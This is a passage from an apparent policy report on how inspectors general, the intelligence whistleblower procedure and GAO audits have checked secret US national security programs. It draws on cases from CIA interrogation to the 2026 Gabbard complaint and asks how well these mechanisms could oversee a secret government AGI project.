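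The inspector general found that guidance to interrogators had been inadequate at first but had improved considerably, and that detention and interrogation had produced intelligence that helped identify and catch other terrorists. The office was more cautious about the claim that particular techniques had obtained information that would otherwise have been unavailable, and the Senate's investigators later rejected that claim. The inspector general also cited the CIA's general counsel, who recalled no objections from committee leaders at their briefings in early 2003.

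According to Sinnar, the review reportedly helped lead the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel to temporarily withdraw its legal support for coercive interrogation. Under new leadership, the office approved harsh methods again at the CIA's request. In 2007, the CIA opened an investigation of the inspector general's office. In 2009, Attorney General Eric Holder said that reading the review had helped persuade him to reopen criminal investigations into unauthorized techniques.

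It helped Congress much less at the time, because most members of the Senate committee did not learn of the techniques until more than two years after the inspector general finished.

### The audit of national security letters

After the Patriot Act of 2001 loosened the rules for national security letters, the FBI's requests through them grew from about 8,500 in 2000 to about 47,000 in 2005. One letter can contain several requests, such as for the records of seven phone numbers. Investigators for the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007) visited four field offices and examined 77 case files and 293 letters from 2003 through 2005.

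The investigators found 22 possible violations that agents had not reported, or about one for every 13 letters. These were in 17 of the files, or 22 percent. Over the same three years, all the FBI's offices together had reported only 26 possible violations to its lawyers. In 60 percent of the files, staff had broken the FBI's internal rules on approving and documenting letters.

The sample was not random, so 22 percent is not a reliable national rate, although the inspector general saw no reason to think the four offices were unusual. Ten of the 22 violations were mistakes by the companies that received the letters, such as sending records for too long a period. The inspector general found no sign that agents had broken the rules on purpose; many had confused one legal authority with another.

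The audit also found that Congress had received inaccurate classified reports. Twice a year, the Justice Department gave Congress a classified count of the FBI's requests, drawn from an FBI database. In the files they checked, the investigators found 22 percent more requests than the database recorded. Late data entry alone had kept almost 4,600 requests out of the reports. The FBI warned Congress in March 2006 that the figures might be wrong, but did not say how many requests were missing. Even a legislator with full clearance could not have found the error by reading the reports closely, because the missing requests were in the files of FBI field offices.

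The most serious discovery involved a counterterrorism unit at FBI headquarters. Between March 2003 and December 2005, the unit sent three phone companies at least 739 "exigent letters" seeking records on about 3,000 phone numbers. Officials wrote that the requests were urgent and that they had already submitted subpoenas to federal prosecutors. The inspector general could not confirm that this was true for any of the first 25 letters in a random sample of 88. Some requests had no connection to an open investigation. FBI lawyers learned of the practice in late 2004 and spent nearly two years advising the unit on how to fix it.

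Sinnar reports that use of the letters fell sharply once officials knew the inspector general was looking into the practice, and that the FBI then banned it. A year after the audit, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General checked on the FBI's corrections in *A Review of the FBI's Use of National Security Letters* (2008).

The FBI kept most of its power to collect records. It later claimed a new legal basis for asking phone companies to hand over customer records, and by 2012 Congress had not acted on the inspector general's request to control it. The FBI's *Response to DOJ Inspector General's Report* (2007) called national security letters "indispensable" and said the bureau was pleased that the inspector general agreed about their value.

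### Errors in surveillance applications

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which had approved the phone records program, also rules on FBI requests to wiretap suspected foreign agents inside the United States. Only the government appears before the judge, and the target can almost never challenge the evidence later. The court therefore depends on the FBI to state the facts correctly and to include any that help the target.

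In 2016 and 2017, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, after senior Justice Department officials had signed off on each one. The department's inspector general told the Senate in *DOJ OIG FISA Report* (Horowitz, 2019) that investigators had examined more than a million documents and conducted over 170 interviews. They found seven significant errors or omissions in the first application and 17 across all four. For example, FBI agents left out that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency from 2008 to 2013 and had told it about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. They also failed to tell the department about an interview that cast doubt on the informant reports central to the case.

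Investigators found no documentary or testimonial evidence of intentional misconduct by the agents who helped prepare the applications, but they did not get satisfactory explanations. Horowitz would not speculate whether the court would have refused the orders if it had known everything.

The inspector general then checked whether the problem was more widespread. Since 2001, the FBI's Woods Procedures have required agents to keep a file of documents supporting every fact in an application. Auditors visited eight field offices and selected 29 applications from more than 700. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) reported that the FBI could not find the files for four of them. It also reported that the other 25 all contained facts that the files did not properly support, with an average of about 20 problems each.

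The FBI and the Justice Department already had their own accuracy checks. Their reviewers had looked at 42 applications from those eight offices and recorded about 390 problems, even though agents knew in advance which applications the reviewers would check. FBI headquarters had never analyzed the combined results.

Four days after the memorandum on the 29 applications, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered the government to respond to the new problems, according to its *Order Granting Extension of Time* (2020). The court had already issued an opinion on the Page findings in March (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2020).

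The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reported the final results. The Justice Department had told the court of 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered four of them material, meaning they might have affected the court's decision. Auditors found another 209 statements that the files did not support, although the FBI later located the evidence elsewhere. At least 183 of more than 7,000 applications over five years had a missing or incomplete file. The FBI and the department agreed to all ten of the inspector general's recommendations and had already done enough to close five.

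The department, judging its own applications, deemed fewer than 2 percent of the errors material, and a defender of the FBI could reasonably call most of them poor paperwork. The auditors checked only whether the files supported what agents wrote, not whether agents had left facts out. Omissions were a large part of what went wrong in the Page case, and the audit reveals little about how common they were elsewhere.

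### Five reviews compared

Sinnar's *Protecting Rights from Within?* (2013) examined five inspector general reviews of national security practices. The reviews covered CIA interrogation, national security letters, the detention of immigrants after September 11, the transfer of Canadian citizen Maher Arar to Syria, and the military's monitoring of political protests. The reviews varied a good deal in independence and rigor.

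The best inspector general reports publicly revealed violations that no court had examined. Nobody could have sued over the FBI's exigent letters, for instance, because the people whose records it obtained did not know about the letters. Agencies, especially the Justice Department, also adopted many of the procedural changes that inspectors general proposed. A court would probably have struggled to design such detailed reforms.

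Most people whose rights the agencies violated in the five cases received no remedy, although criticism from the Justice Department's inspector general helped some former immigrant detainees win a settlement. Agencies also kept most of their legal discretion. None of the reviews led to a new policy that banned extreme interrogation methods or limited the power to detain immigrants.

The inspectors general compared officials' conduct with statutes, regulations and internal rules but did not decide whether it violated the Constitution. Sinnar suggests that they may have considered such questions outside their expertise, or a matter for the Office of Legal Counsel. They helped hold lower-level employees to account but generally did not recommend discipline for senior leaders, even when they found serious mismanagement, as in the review of the exigent letters.

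Five cases are too few to show how inspectors general usually perform, and all five reviews became public, at least in part. Nobody outside the government can say whether reviews that stayed secret were as thorough, or whether agencies acted on them.

### How strong a check is this?

Inspectors general are probably the strongest check within the executive branch. They report to Congress as well as the executive, whereas the Intelligence Oversight Board and the office that handles complaints about Justice Department attorneys report only to the executive. In *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive*, Sinnar (2015) compared an inspector general with a civil rights office and a civil liberties board. The inspector general exposed violations and brought about reform, while the civil rights office struggled for influence under several administrations and the civil liberties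 board overcame presidential neglect only with the help of the Snowden controversy.

The three investigations support this view. The CIA lawyer who watched the tapes, the FBI lawyers who knew of the exigent letters and the officials who reviewed surveillance applications all had access to important evidence, but they worked for the organizations whose conduct they were checking. The 2007 audit found that some FBI field office lawyers were reluctant to question requests for national security letters because they reported to the head of the office, whose subordinates had already approved the investigation.

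A serious weakness of inspector general reviews is that they often come late. The Page report came more than three years after the first surveillance order, and surveillance had already ended in all 29 cases that auditors later sampled. An inspector general can sometimes act sooner. The CIA's started a review while interrogations continued, and officials may behave better when they know someone is investigating. But that review took about 16 months, and the managers of an AGI program could train a new system and hand it to the military in that time.

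Critics also say, mostly correctly, that inspectors general look for broken rules and ignore unwise policies. In the 2019 review, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General said its role was not to "second-guess discretionary judgments" that complied with the department's rules. It found that the rules let a first-level FBI supervisor approve the use of informants against a presidential campaign, but it could only recommend stricter rules. One exception came in 2003, when the same office sharply criticized the detention of immigrants even though the Office of Legal Counsel had deemed it lawful.

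In an AGI program, an inspector general could usefully determine whether managers had run every safety test their own rules required and reported the results honestly. But if the rules required few tests, managers could follow them all and still build something dangerous. The decision to go ahead would probably count as a discretionary judgment.

Secrecy also weakens the influence of inspectors general. *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General* attributes most of their power to informal pressure, such as published reports, bad press and anger in Congress, because they cannot order an agency to change. They can also refer crimes to prosecutors. If a program stays completely secret, its inspector general cannot use press coverage or public opinion to push for change and has to rely on a few cleared legislators, who may already support the program.

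The CIA's inspector general finished the interrogation review six months before the 2004 presidential election. Voters could not read the fuller version until seven months after President Bush left office.

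## How the executive can block, remove or bypass an inspector general

The CIA's director could legally have stopped the inspector general's interrogation review. The U.S. Code lets the director prohibit an audit, inspection, investigation or subpoena to protect "vital national security interests of the United States". Inspectors general have exposed misconduct inside secret programs partly because agency heads did not use such powers.

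### Stopping a review

The Director of National Intelligence has much the same power over the inspector general for the whole intelligence community. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, the Director may stop a review at any stage but must send the intelligence committees a classified statement of reasons within seven days. The inspector general may then send the committees comments, but the committees cannot order the review to resume.

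The secretary of homeland security has wider control. Another section of the U.S. Code places the department's inspector general under the secretary's "authority, direction, and control" when an audit needs sensitive information about intelligence or counterterrorism. The secretary may block access to the information as well as the audit itself. The secretary must give the inspector general written reasons within seven days, and the inspector general has 30 days to send them to Congress with a response.

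The argument for these powers is that they prevent leaks, and it would apply to an AGI program's model weights as much as to a live operation. But under the intelligence statute, a high level of classification is not enough by itself to deny records to the inspector general. Auditors could also check most safety tests without taking a copy of the model.

An agency can obstruct an inspector general without formally using any of these powers. *Undoing Accountability*, Pasternak's report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that in March 2026 the Homeland Security inspector general told Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" the office's work for several months. The department had revoked or denied access to at least eight databases. The inspector general wrote that this "intransigence" was impeding a criminal investigation with national security implications.

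A month earlier the department's general counsel, James Percival, had asked for a list of the office's open audits and investigations and suggested that the secretary could shut investigations down. The statute gives him some support where the work involves intelligence or counterterrorism. But a secretary who formally stops an audit must give written reasons that Congress will read, whereas if an official cancels a database login, Congress may not find out until the inspector general complains.

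The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community also has trouble getting records. The law provides for "direct access", but the office's *Semiannual Report* (2026) disclosed "substantive delays" between October 2025 and March 2026. Investigators have no technical means of reaching most records outside the Director's own office, so they often depend on units that may be "closely associated with or even led by subjects" of the inquiry.

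The inspector general cannot subpoena federal agencies but, like the Senate, can subpoena a private company and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The office issued no subpoenas in those six months.

### Removing the inspector general

A president can also remove the inspector general leading an inquiry. Just Security's *Should Inspectors General Be Moved to the Legislative Branch* traces the current limits to two laws. Since 2008 the president has had to give Congress written notice at least 30 days before removing an inspector general. A 2022 law added that the notice must include detailed, case-specific reasons, but neither law restricts what those reasons may be. Congress can use the 30 days to try to change the president's mind, and the president generally may not suspend the inspector general during that time.

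When the intelligence community's inspector general leaves, the office's second-in-command normally takes over. The president may choose someone else, but only a senior employee of an inspector general's office who has worked in one for at least 90 of the previous 365 days. Lawfare (2025) predicted that these limits would make it "hard, but not impossible" to install loyalists. The Congressional Research Service (2023) pointed out that acting inspectors general may not have the same protection against removal as confirmed ones.

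On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. The White House notified each in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities," and the dismissals took effect immediately. Pasternak counts at least four more dismissals since then. Trump fired Paul Martin, the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development, one day after Martin's office warned that staff cuts had weakened controls on humanitarian aid. René Rocque, the acting inspector general at the Education Department, lost the post less than two weeks after telling House committees that the department was withholding documents and access to staff. The timing probably makes other inspectors general more cautious, though it does not prove a motive.

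Eight of the 17 sued, including Robert Storch, the former Defense Department inspector general. On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that it was "obvious" Trump had broken the law, but refused to reinstate them, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reports that Reyes wrote that losing 30 days in the job "is not irreparable harm". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* explains that even if the court reinstated them, Trump could give proper notice and remove them again a month later.

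The ruling left the notice rule with little practical force, because a president can ignore it and still keep the inspector general out of office. In October, Trump dismissed the inspector general of the Export-Import Bank, again without giving proper notice or a reason, according to Pasternak.

#### The administration's defense

The administration mainly argues that Article II of the Constitution gives the president all executive power, including the part that inspectors general exercise, so Congress cannot make the president wait or give reasons before removing one. The argument is serious because the Supreme Court has struck down several other limits on removal. But a notice rule intrudes less than those limits did, since it leaves the final decision to the president. Reyes did not need to settle the question, because the inspectors general would have lost their request for reinstatement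 either way.

Trump also called the dismissals "a very common thing to do". The best precedent is from 1981, when President Reagan removed every inspector general, but Congress did not require 30 days' notice until 2008. Presidents Obama and Biden each removed one inspector general.

#### New appointees and smaller budgets

A president may not need to block an inspector general who already shares the administration's aims. Pasternak cites a Government Executive finding that six of the eight inspectors general Trump had appointed since January 2025 had earlier held political or policy jobs in his administrations. One was Christopher Fox, whom the Senate confirmed as the intelligence community's inspector general on October 7, 2025. According to the *Inspector General* page of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, Fox had most recently been a senior adviser to the Director, Tulsi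 Gabbard. His new job included overseeing her. This gives people outside the office a reason to doubt his findings, even if they are correct.

In fall 2025 the administration also withheld funds Congress had approved for the council that coordinates inspectors general. The council furloughed 25 employees and warned that 28 offices would lose the websites where whistleblowers file anonymous complaints. After pressure from Congress, the administration released some of the money. Newhouse (2025) reported in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* that lawmakers in both parties warned the administration's moves would discourage whistleblowing.

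By Pasternak's figures, total staff in these offices has fallen about 12 percent since 2024. The office of the Defense Department's inspector general, which would probably oversee a Pentagon AGI project, shrank from 1,874 employees to 1,616. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) also describes canceled reports and deleted web pages.

### The urgent concern procedure

Since 1998, intelligence employees have had a legal way to send a classified complaint to Congress through an inspector general. The complaint must involve an "urgent concern", which covers three kinds of misconduct. The first is a serious problem, abuse or violation of law in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity, provided it is a matter of national security and more than a difference of opinion about public policy. The second is lying to Congress or deliberately withholding important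 facts about an intelligence activity. The third is punishing an employee for reporting an urgent concern.

The employee files a written complaint, or the inspector general writes down a spoken one. Once the employee confirms that they intend to tell Congress, the inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees with any comments. The inspector general must tell the employee about each step within three days.

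If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee may still take it to the committees. But they must first notify the Director, through the inspector general, and then obtain and follow the Director's instructions for contacting the committees securely. The statute sets no deadline for those instructions. It also bars courts from reviewing actions the Director or inspector general takes under the procedure, though a lawyer might argue that failing to give instructions is not an "action".

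Employees of the NSA and three other Defense Department intelligence agencies may complain to the department's inspector general instead, and FBI employees may complain to the Justice Department's. Under those rules, an agency head with a conflict of interest returns the complaint to the inspector general, who sends it to the Director of National Intelligence. The section of the law on the intelligence community's own inspector general has no such rule, so a complaint about the Director still goes through the Director.

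### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

On August 12, 2019, a CIA employee filed a complaint alleging that President Trump had used a July phone call to press Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, judged the complaint urgent and apparently credible, and sent it to the acting Director, Joseph Maguire, on August 26. Maguire did not forward it by the September 2 deadline.

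The next day the Justice Department advised that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because the alleged conduct did not relate to an intelligence activity under the Director's authority. This reading was plausible, since the complaint was about the president's diplomacy. But it also let lawyers who answered to the president overrule the inspector general on whether Congress would receive a complaint about the president.

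On September 9 Atkinson told the House intelligence committee that the complaint existed, without revealing what it alleged. The committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, issued a subpoena, and newspapers soon reported the connection to Ukraine. The administration gave Congress the complaint on September 25, about three weeks after the deadline, and the public could read most of it the next day. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him. In April 2020 Trump dismissed Atkinson.

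Under Gabbard, ODNI later attacked Atkinson's work in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), objecting that neither the complainant nor a key witness had firsthand knowledge of the call and that Atkinson never asked for the transcript. The complainant had also failed to tell investigators about an earlier contact with Democratic committee staff. These are fair criticisms, but the law gave Atkinson only 14 days and required him to decide only whether the complaint appeared credible. The White House released its own record of the call on September 25, after which nobody had to rely on secondhand accounts.

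In 2022 Congress gave the inspector general "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. This closed the gap the Justice Department had used in 2019 but set no deadline for the Director's security instructions.

### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

The second complaint concerned Gabbard, who was Director of National Intelligence until June 2026. It alleged that, for political purposes, officials had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report and an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. News organizations linked the intelligence report to an intercepted call in which two foreigners discussed someone close to Trump. Nextgov/FCW said in *Gabbard's office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026) that it could not independently verify that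 reporting.

#### When the complaint was filed and who saw it

Officials usually date the complaint to May 2025, but Whistleblower Aid (2026), which represents the complainant, gave a fuller timeline in a letter to Gabbard's general counsel. The complainant filed a single page in mid-April and completed the submission with classified evidence on May 21. On June 4 the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, found that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but could not determine whether they appeared credible.

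The complainant learned of this on June 6 and asked that day for instructions on contacting the committees. On June 9, after receiving new evidence, Johnson found that the first allegation did not appear credible, and she still could not assess the second. According to Whistleblower Aid, nobody told the complainant about the revised finding until the following February, despite the three-day notice rule.

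The inspector general's office asked Gabbard's office for the instructions at least once a month. Fox raised the matter with Gabbard in December, and she gave final approval to send the complaint to Congress on January 30, 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for 'political purposes'*.

The Gang of Eight began to see the complaint on February 2, 241 days after the complainant's request and the day The Wall Street Journal revealed it. Newsday reported that some lawmakers and their staff read copies that Monday and that others were due to see it on Wednesday. Officials hand-delivered a heavily redacted version, allowed no notes and took it back afterward. The other members of the intelligence committees did not receive it.

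The eight leaders then asked for the intelligence report behind the complaint. Gabbard's office refused to give them an unredacted copy, citing executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some communications confidential. In a February 24 letter, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the committees' senior Democrats, called this unprecedented and said that, as they understood it, the complainant still had no security instructions (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

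#### Who was responsible for the delay?

Gabbard denied hiding the complaint, saying in the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint* that she had never possessed it and had first seen it about two weeks earlier, when she reviewed it to decide how to share it. She blamed the complainant for including highly sensitive intelligence. She also said the 21-day limit Warner cited (the 14 days plus the seven) applied only to complaints found urgent and credible.

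Fox supported parts of this account. He told Congress that the intelligence was the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent concern complaint, and that officials would ordinarily brief only the Gang of Eight on it. According to The Independent, he also cited a government shutdown, staff turnover and the legal complexity of the allegations. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) reported Fox's account of the December meeting, at which Gabbard said she had not known about the problem. Gabbard said her acting general counsel had never told her that the instructions were outstanding. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, called the complaint not credible and said officials had handled it lawfully.

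Warner said he thought the delay was an effort to "bury" the complaint. Andrew Bakaj, the complainant's lawyer, wrote that it was hard to avoid concluding that Gabbard was deliberately obstructing his client. He added that the original page contained no specially restricted information and that investigators asked for the classified evidence later.

Gabbard seems to be right about the 21 days. The inspector general's office reads the law the same way, and a flow chart in its *Semiannual Report* shows that only complaints that appear credible go to the Director. The finding against the first allegation also came from Johnson, who took the job before Gabbard's appointees arrived. Greenblatt (2026), one of the inspectors general Trump dismissed and a former chair of their council, vouched for Johnson's independence in *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter*. He also criticized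 Gabbard for placing an adviser, Dennis Kirk, in Johnson's office on May 9, while the complaint was pending. Gabbard's press secretary said Kirk was part of a transition team and had found evidence of politicization there.

Gabbard's defense is weaker on the security instructions. Her general counsel argued that the law set no deadline for them, and Bakaj conceded that this might be technically correct. But the complainant was entitled to go to the committees whether or not the allegations were credible, and choosing a secure room did not require eight months. Even if Gabbard did not know, her office had received repeated requests, including one that the complainant's lawyers addressed to her by name on November 21.

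In 2019 Atkinson told Congress that a complaint existed within about a week of the missed deadline, so Schiff could demand it. In 2025 the inspector general's office kept asking the Director's office for instructions while most of Congress heard nothing. Neither complaint reached Congress the way its author wanted, and public attention probably made both harder to ignore.

### What an employee of a secret AGI effort could do

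Between October 2025 and March 2026, the intelligence community inspector general's hotline handled 1,177 new contacts. Of these, 318 were complaints, the most in any half-year since at least October 2022. Only seven people used the urgent concern procedure, and none of their complaints reached Congress in that period. The inspector general found that three of the complaints were not urgent concerns and ruled two complainants ineligible. One person withdrew, and one case was still open.

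With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether the inspector general was too strict. One rejected complaint was about how an office had handled an employment dispute, which hardly belongs in this procedure. But one ineligible complainant alleged that a defense contractor had misused top secret information to make products it sold to foreign militaries. The inspector general rejected that complaint because the complainant's employer did not qualify, and referred it to the Defense Department's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies.

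The same rule could exclude many people working on AGI. Suppose an engineer at an AI company learns that managers hid a failed safety test. If the company is doing the work for the NSA, the engineer can use the procedure, even after leaving the job. If the customer is a Pentagon office or an Energy Department laboratory outside the intelligence community, the engineer probably cannot, and would have to use that department's ordinary hotline. An engineer at a company with no government contract could not use the procedure, even if officials were privately steering the work. In a secret program, the engineer might not know who the customer was.

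The complaint would also have to fit the definition. Hiding the failed test from Congress would probably qualify if the program was an intelligence activity. A warning that the agency was building AGI too quickly might not qualify, because officials could call it a difference of opinion about policy. The inspector general would decide, and a cautious one could follow the Justice Department's narrow 2019 reading.

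The engineer would also have to decide whether to attach the test results. Attaching them might make the complaint so sensitive that only eight legislators could read it, without taking notes. But the inspector general might be unable to judge the complaint credible within 14 days without seeing the results. The best option would probably be a short complaint that included the location of the results, provided investigators could get into the system.

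The law forbids reprisals. Since December 2024 it has also protected people who give an inspector general classified information that they were not cleared to see, as long as they follow security procedures. This would help an engineer who came across another team's results. But complaints about reprisals can take years to resolve. The inspector general's office completed six such investigations in the same half-year, four of which had 2023 case numbers, and partly upheld one.

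An employee would also have reason to worry about prosecution and finding a lawyer. In his April 2026 *Warner Statement on Gabbard's Criminal Referral of Lawful Whistleblower*, Warner (2026) accused Gabbard of referring an unnamed intelligence whistleblower for prosecution in apparent retaliation. The administration had revoked the security clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represented the 2019 complainant and represents the 2025 one. According to the Knight Institute, which supports Zaid in the case, a court temporarily blocked the revocation in December 2025 and the government appealed.

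Like anyone who files an urgent concern complaint, the engineer could tell a member or staff member of either intelligence committee, without the Director's permission, that the complaint had been filed and on what date, but not what it alleged. The committee could then ask the inspector general about it. Whistleblower Aid sent both committees a copy of its November 21 letter to Gabbard, and three months later its client was still waiting for instructions.

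## Auditing secret programs and secret budgets

The president can dismiss an inspector general, but not the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The comptroller general works for Congress, serves a single 15-year term and can be removed only through impeachment or a joint resolution. GAO also examines whether a program works and is worth its cost, which inspectors general tend not to do. It has worked inside classified weapons programs for decades, but the CIA has kept it from auditing the agency since 1962.

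### What GAO can demand

GAO may evaluate any program the government carries out under existing law, on its own initiative or when a chamber of Congress or a committee with jurisdiction asks. Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, every agency must give GAO the information GAO requires about the agency's activities, organization and finances, and GAO may inspect the agency's records.

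If an agency stalls, the comptroller general can write to its head, who has 20 days to respond. GAO can then report the refusal to the president and Congress, and 20 days later it can sue. GAO can also subpoena a company's records if a law or an agreement gives it access to them. An AI company building a model for the Pentagon might therefore receive a GAO subpoena, but a company spending only its own money probably would not.

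According to the Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* (2002), GAO has had the power to sue since 1980 but first used it in 2002, to seek the records of an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney. A judge dismissed the case that December, and GAO did not appeal. In 2017 Congress reaffirmed that GAO may go to court for records.

GAO cannot sue or issue a subpoena for records if they concern activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, if another statute specifically exempts them, or if the president or the budget director certifies that releasing certain deliberative or law enforcement papers would substantially impair government operations. The CIA's director can also make confidential payments without giving auditors receipts. Under the U.S. Code's *Auditing expenditures approved without vouchers*, the president may exempt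 other sensitive intelligence transactions from the rules on auditing such "unvouchered" spending.

The intelligence exception limits what GAO can enforce, but it contains no language allowing agencies to ignore GAO's requests, and GAO has always maintained that they must still answer. Because nobody can enforce GAO's right to an answer, its access has in practice depended on the agencies' goodwill.

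### How the intelligence agencies kept GAO out

GAO began auditing the CIA's ordinary spending in the late 1940s. It later tried to examine whether the agency's programs were efficient and effective, according to *Central Intelligence Agency*, testimony by a senior GAO official (Hinton, 2001). The CIA agreed in 1959 but restricted what auditors could see. In 1961 the comptroller general concluded that the restrictions made the work impossible, and GAO withdrew the next year with the agreement of the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee.

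GAO later had similar trouble investigating whether someone had diverted uranium from a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, possibly to Israel. As GAO (1979) told Representative John Dingell, the CIA and the FBI refused to provide their files. GAO completed its report by relying heavily on the Energy Department and its own inquiries, and it expected to publish most of it. In June 1978 an FBI official had no objections on grounds of sensitivity, and in August a Justice Department official said the report contained no classified information. In October the FBI decided that the entire report had to be secret, and the CIA agreed. GAO could not overrule them, and it concluded that an unclassified version would leave out too much to be useful.

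#### The 1988 opinion

In June 1988 GAO asked how the government had used information about Manuel Noriega, Panama's military ruler, in setting policy toward the country. The White House asked its lawyers whether it had to cooperate. The Department of Justice's *Investigative Authority of the General Accounting Office* (1988) gave two reasons to refuse. First, GAO could evaluate only programs based on statutes, and foreign policy came from the president's constitutional powers. Second, when Congress set up its system of intelligence oversight in 1980, it intended to receive secret intelligence only through the intelligence committees.

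The second reason has mattered more, because it would apply to almost anything an intelligence agency did. The department relied on the 1980 debates, in which senators said they wanted to cut the number of committees receiving reports on covert action from seven to two. This is reasonable evidence that Congress wanted fewer people to know, but the senators were talking about committees, and the department quoted no passage in which they discussed GAO. Six months earlier, the same Congress had dealt with GAO and intelligence directly in *Public Law 96-226* (1980) and had written narrow exceptions. It would be odd if Congress had then shut GAO out entirely without saying so.

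GAO rejected the opinion, but the agencies followed it. Hinton described a review of intelligence estimates of missile threats in which the CIA refused to discuss even its general process. Officials at three departments said the CIA had asked them not to cooperate. In another review, the CIA would not say how many classified computer systems it had. Secrecy does not explain these refusals well, since many GAO auditors had the necessary clearances. The CIA was far more helpful when GAO wanted a briefing on foreign threats than when GAO's questions looked like oversight.

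The effects spread after 2001. Comptroller General David Walker told the Senate in *Intelligence Reform* (2008) that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had declined to comment on a 2006 GAO report about sharing information on terrorism. The FBI later cited the 1988 opinion when it refused a review of its counterterrorism program, including matters GAO had studied before, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Access to Intel Obstructed by 1988 OLC Opinion*.

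### Directive 114

In 2010 the House tried to settle the dispute by reaffirming GAO's authority over intelligence agencies. After the Obama administration threatened a veto, Congress compromised with the provision now in the U.S. Code's *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States* (2021). It required the Director of National Intelligence to write rules for GAO's access after consulting the comptroller general, which left the decision largely to the side that had been refusing access.

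The result was ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 114, *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), which took effect on June 30 of that year. It directs agencies to cooperate with GAO as fully as possible and bars them from categorically denying its requests. They may not refuse merely because the national intelligence budget pays for a program, an argument the FBI had used. Before denying a request, an agency must look for another way to help, and it must explain any denial in writing.

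The exceptions are broad, though. Agencies are barred from giving GAO information on covert action or on intelligence sources and methods. They should also generally withhold information within the intelligence committees' jurisdiction if GAO wants it for a review of "core" intelligence work, which includes collection, analysis and analytical techniques, counterintelligence, and intelligence funding. Each agency head decides how to apply the rules.

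Gene Dodaro, Walker's successor, welcomed the directive but worried about the word "core". Agencies had previously denied requests by taking what he called "a very expansive view" of intelligence, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO*. A congressional official said he had read the key sentence dozens of times and understood it differently each time.

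The CIA adopted a strict reading in an internal regulation from October 2011, which McClanahan (2022) attached to *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee*. Under it, the CIA will not give GAO the protected information even if an intelligence committee assigns GAO the task. The agency instead sends the information directly to the committee, which then lacks the auditors it wanted to examine it.

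Since the directive, GAO has examined intelligence contractors, facilities and contract management, and a 2014 Senate hearing discussed its work on contractors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Oversight of Intelligence Community Contractors* (2016). McClanahan, a national security lawyer, therefore overstated the directive's effect when he argued that it left GAO with "basically nothing" to investigate. But from 2018 to 2021 Dodaro repeatedly told House appropriators that he needed more help from Congress to get the agencies to cooperate.

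If the NSA built an AGI system to analyze intercepted messages, officials could call the model an analytical technique and deny GAO access to it. Auditors might still be able to examine the contract to build its data center.

### Why weapons programs are more open

The Pentagon has treated GAO differently. Aftergood (2008), in *Statement of Steven Aftergood*, cited a department instruction that required all components to cooperate fully and to provide classified information once they had verified an auditor's clearance. Aftergood, who ran the Federation of American Scientists' project on government secrecy, also found that GAO had produced a classified review of military reconnaissance around 1978, when the government did not yet officially acknowledge the agency that ran the spy satellites.

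GAO also examined special access programs and how well the Pentagon's own auditors covered them. In the 1980s, Congress complained repeatedly that the Pentagon was withholding information about the growing number of these programs. GAO's *Oversight of Special Access Programs Has Increased* found that the Pentagon had responded by centralizing control and doing more audits. However, auditors had trouble getting their staff cleared for individual programs in time.

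The contrast weakens the claim that GAO cannot be trusted with secrets, because a stealth aircraft's design is at least as sensitive as the CIA's personnel forms. It also means GAO could probably audit an AGI project more easily at the Pentagon than at the CIA. Three cases from the 1990s show some of what audits of such spending can find, although GAO did not lead any of them.

#### Timber Wind

Timber Wind was a secret project to build a rocket engine powered by a nuclear reactor. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon's missile defense office, began funding it in 1987. GAO testified that the office wanted rockets that could quickly intercept incoming missiles and lift heavy antimissile weapons into space. Officials made it an unacknowledged special access program, so they would not confirm that it existed.

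Aftergood's organization later obtained a list of several hundred people who had been given access to the program, according to the Federation of American Scientists. One of them, the scientist Stewart Nozette, was convicted years later of attempted espionage in an unrelated matter.

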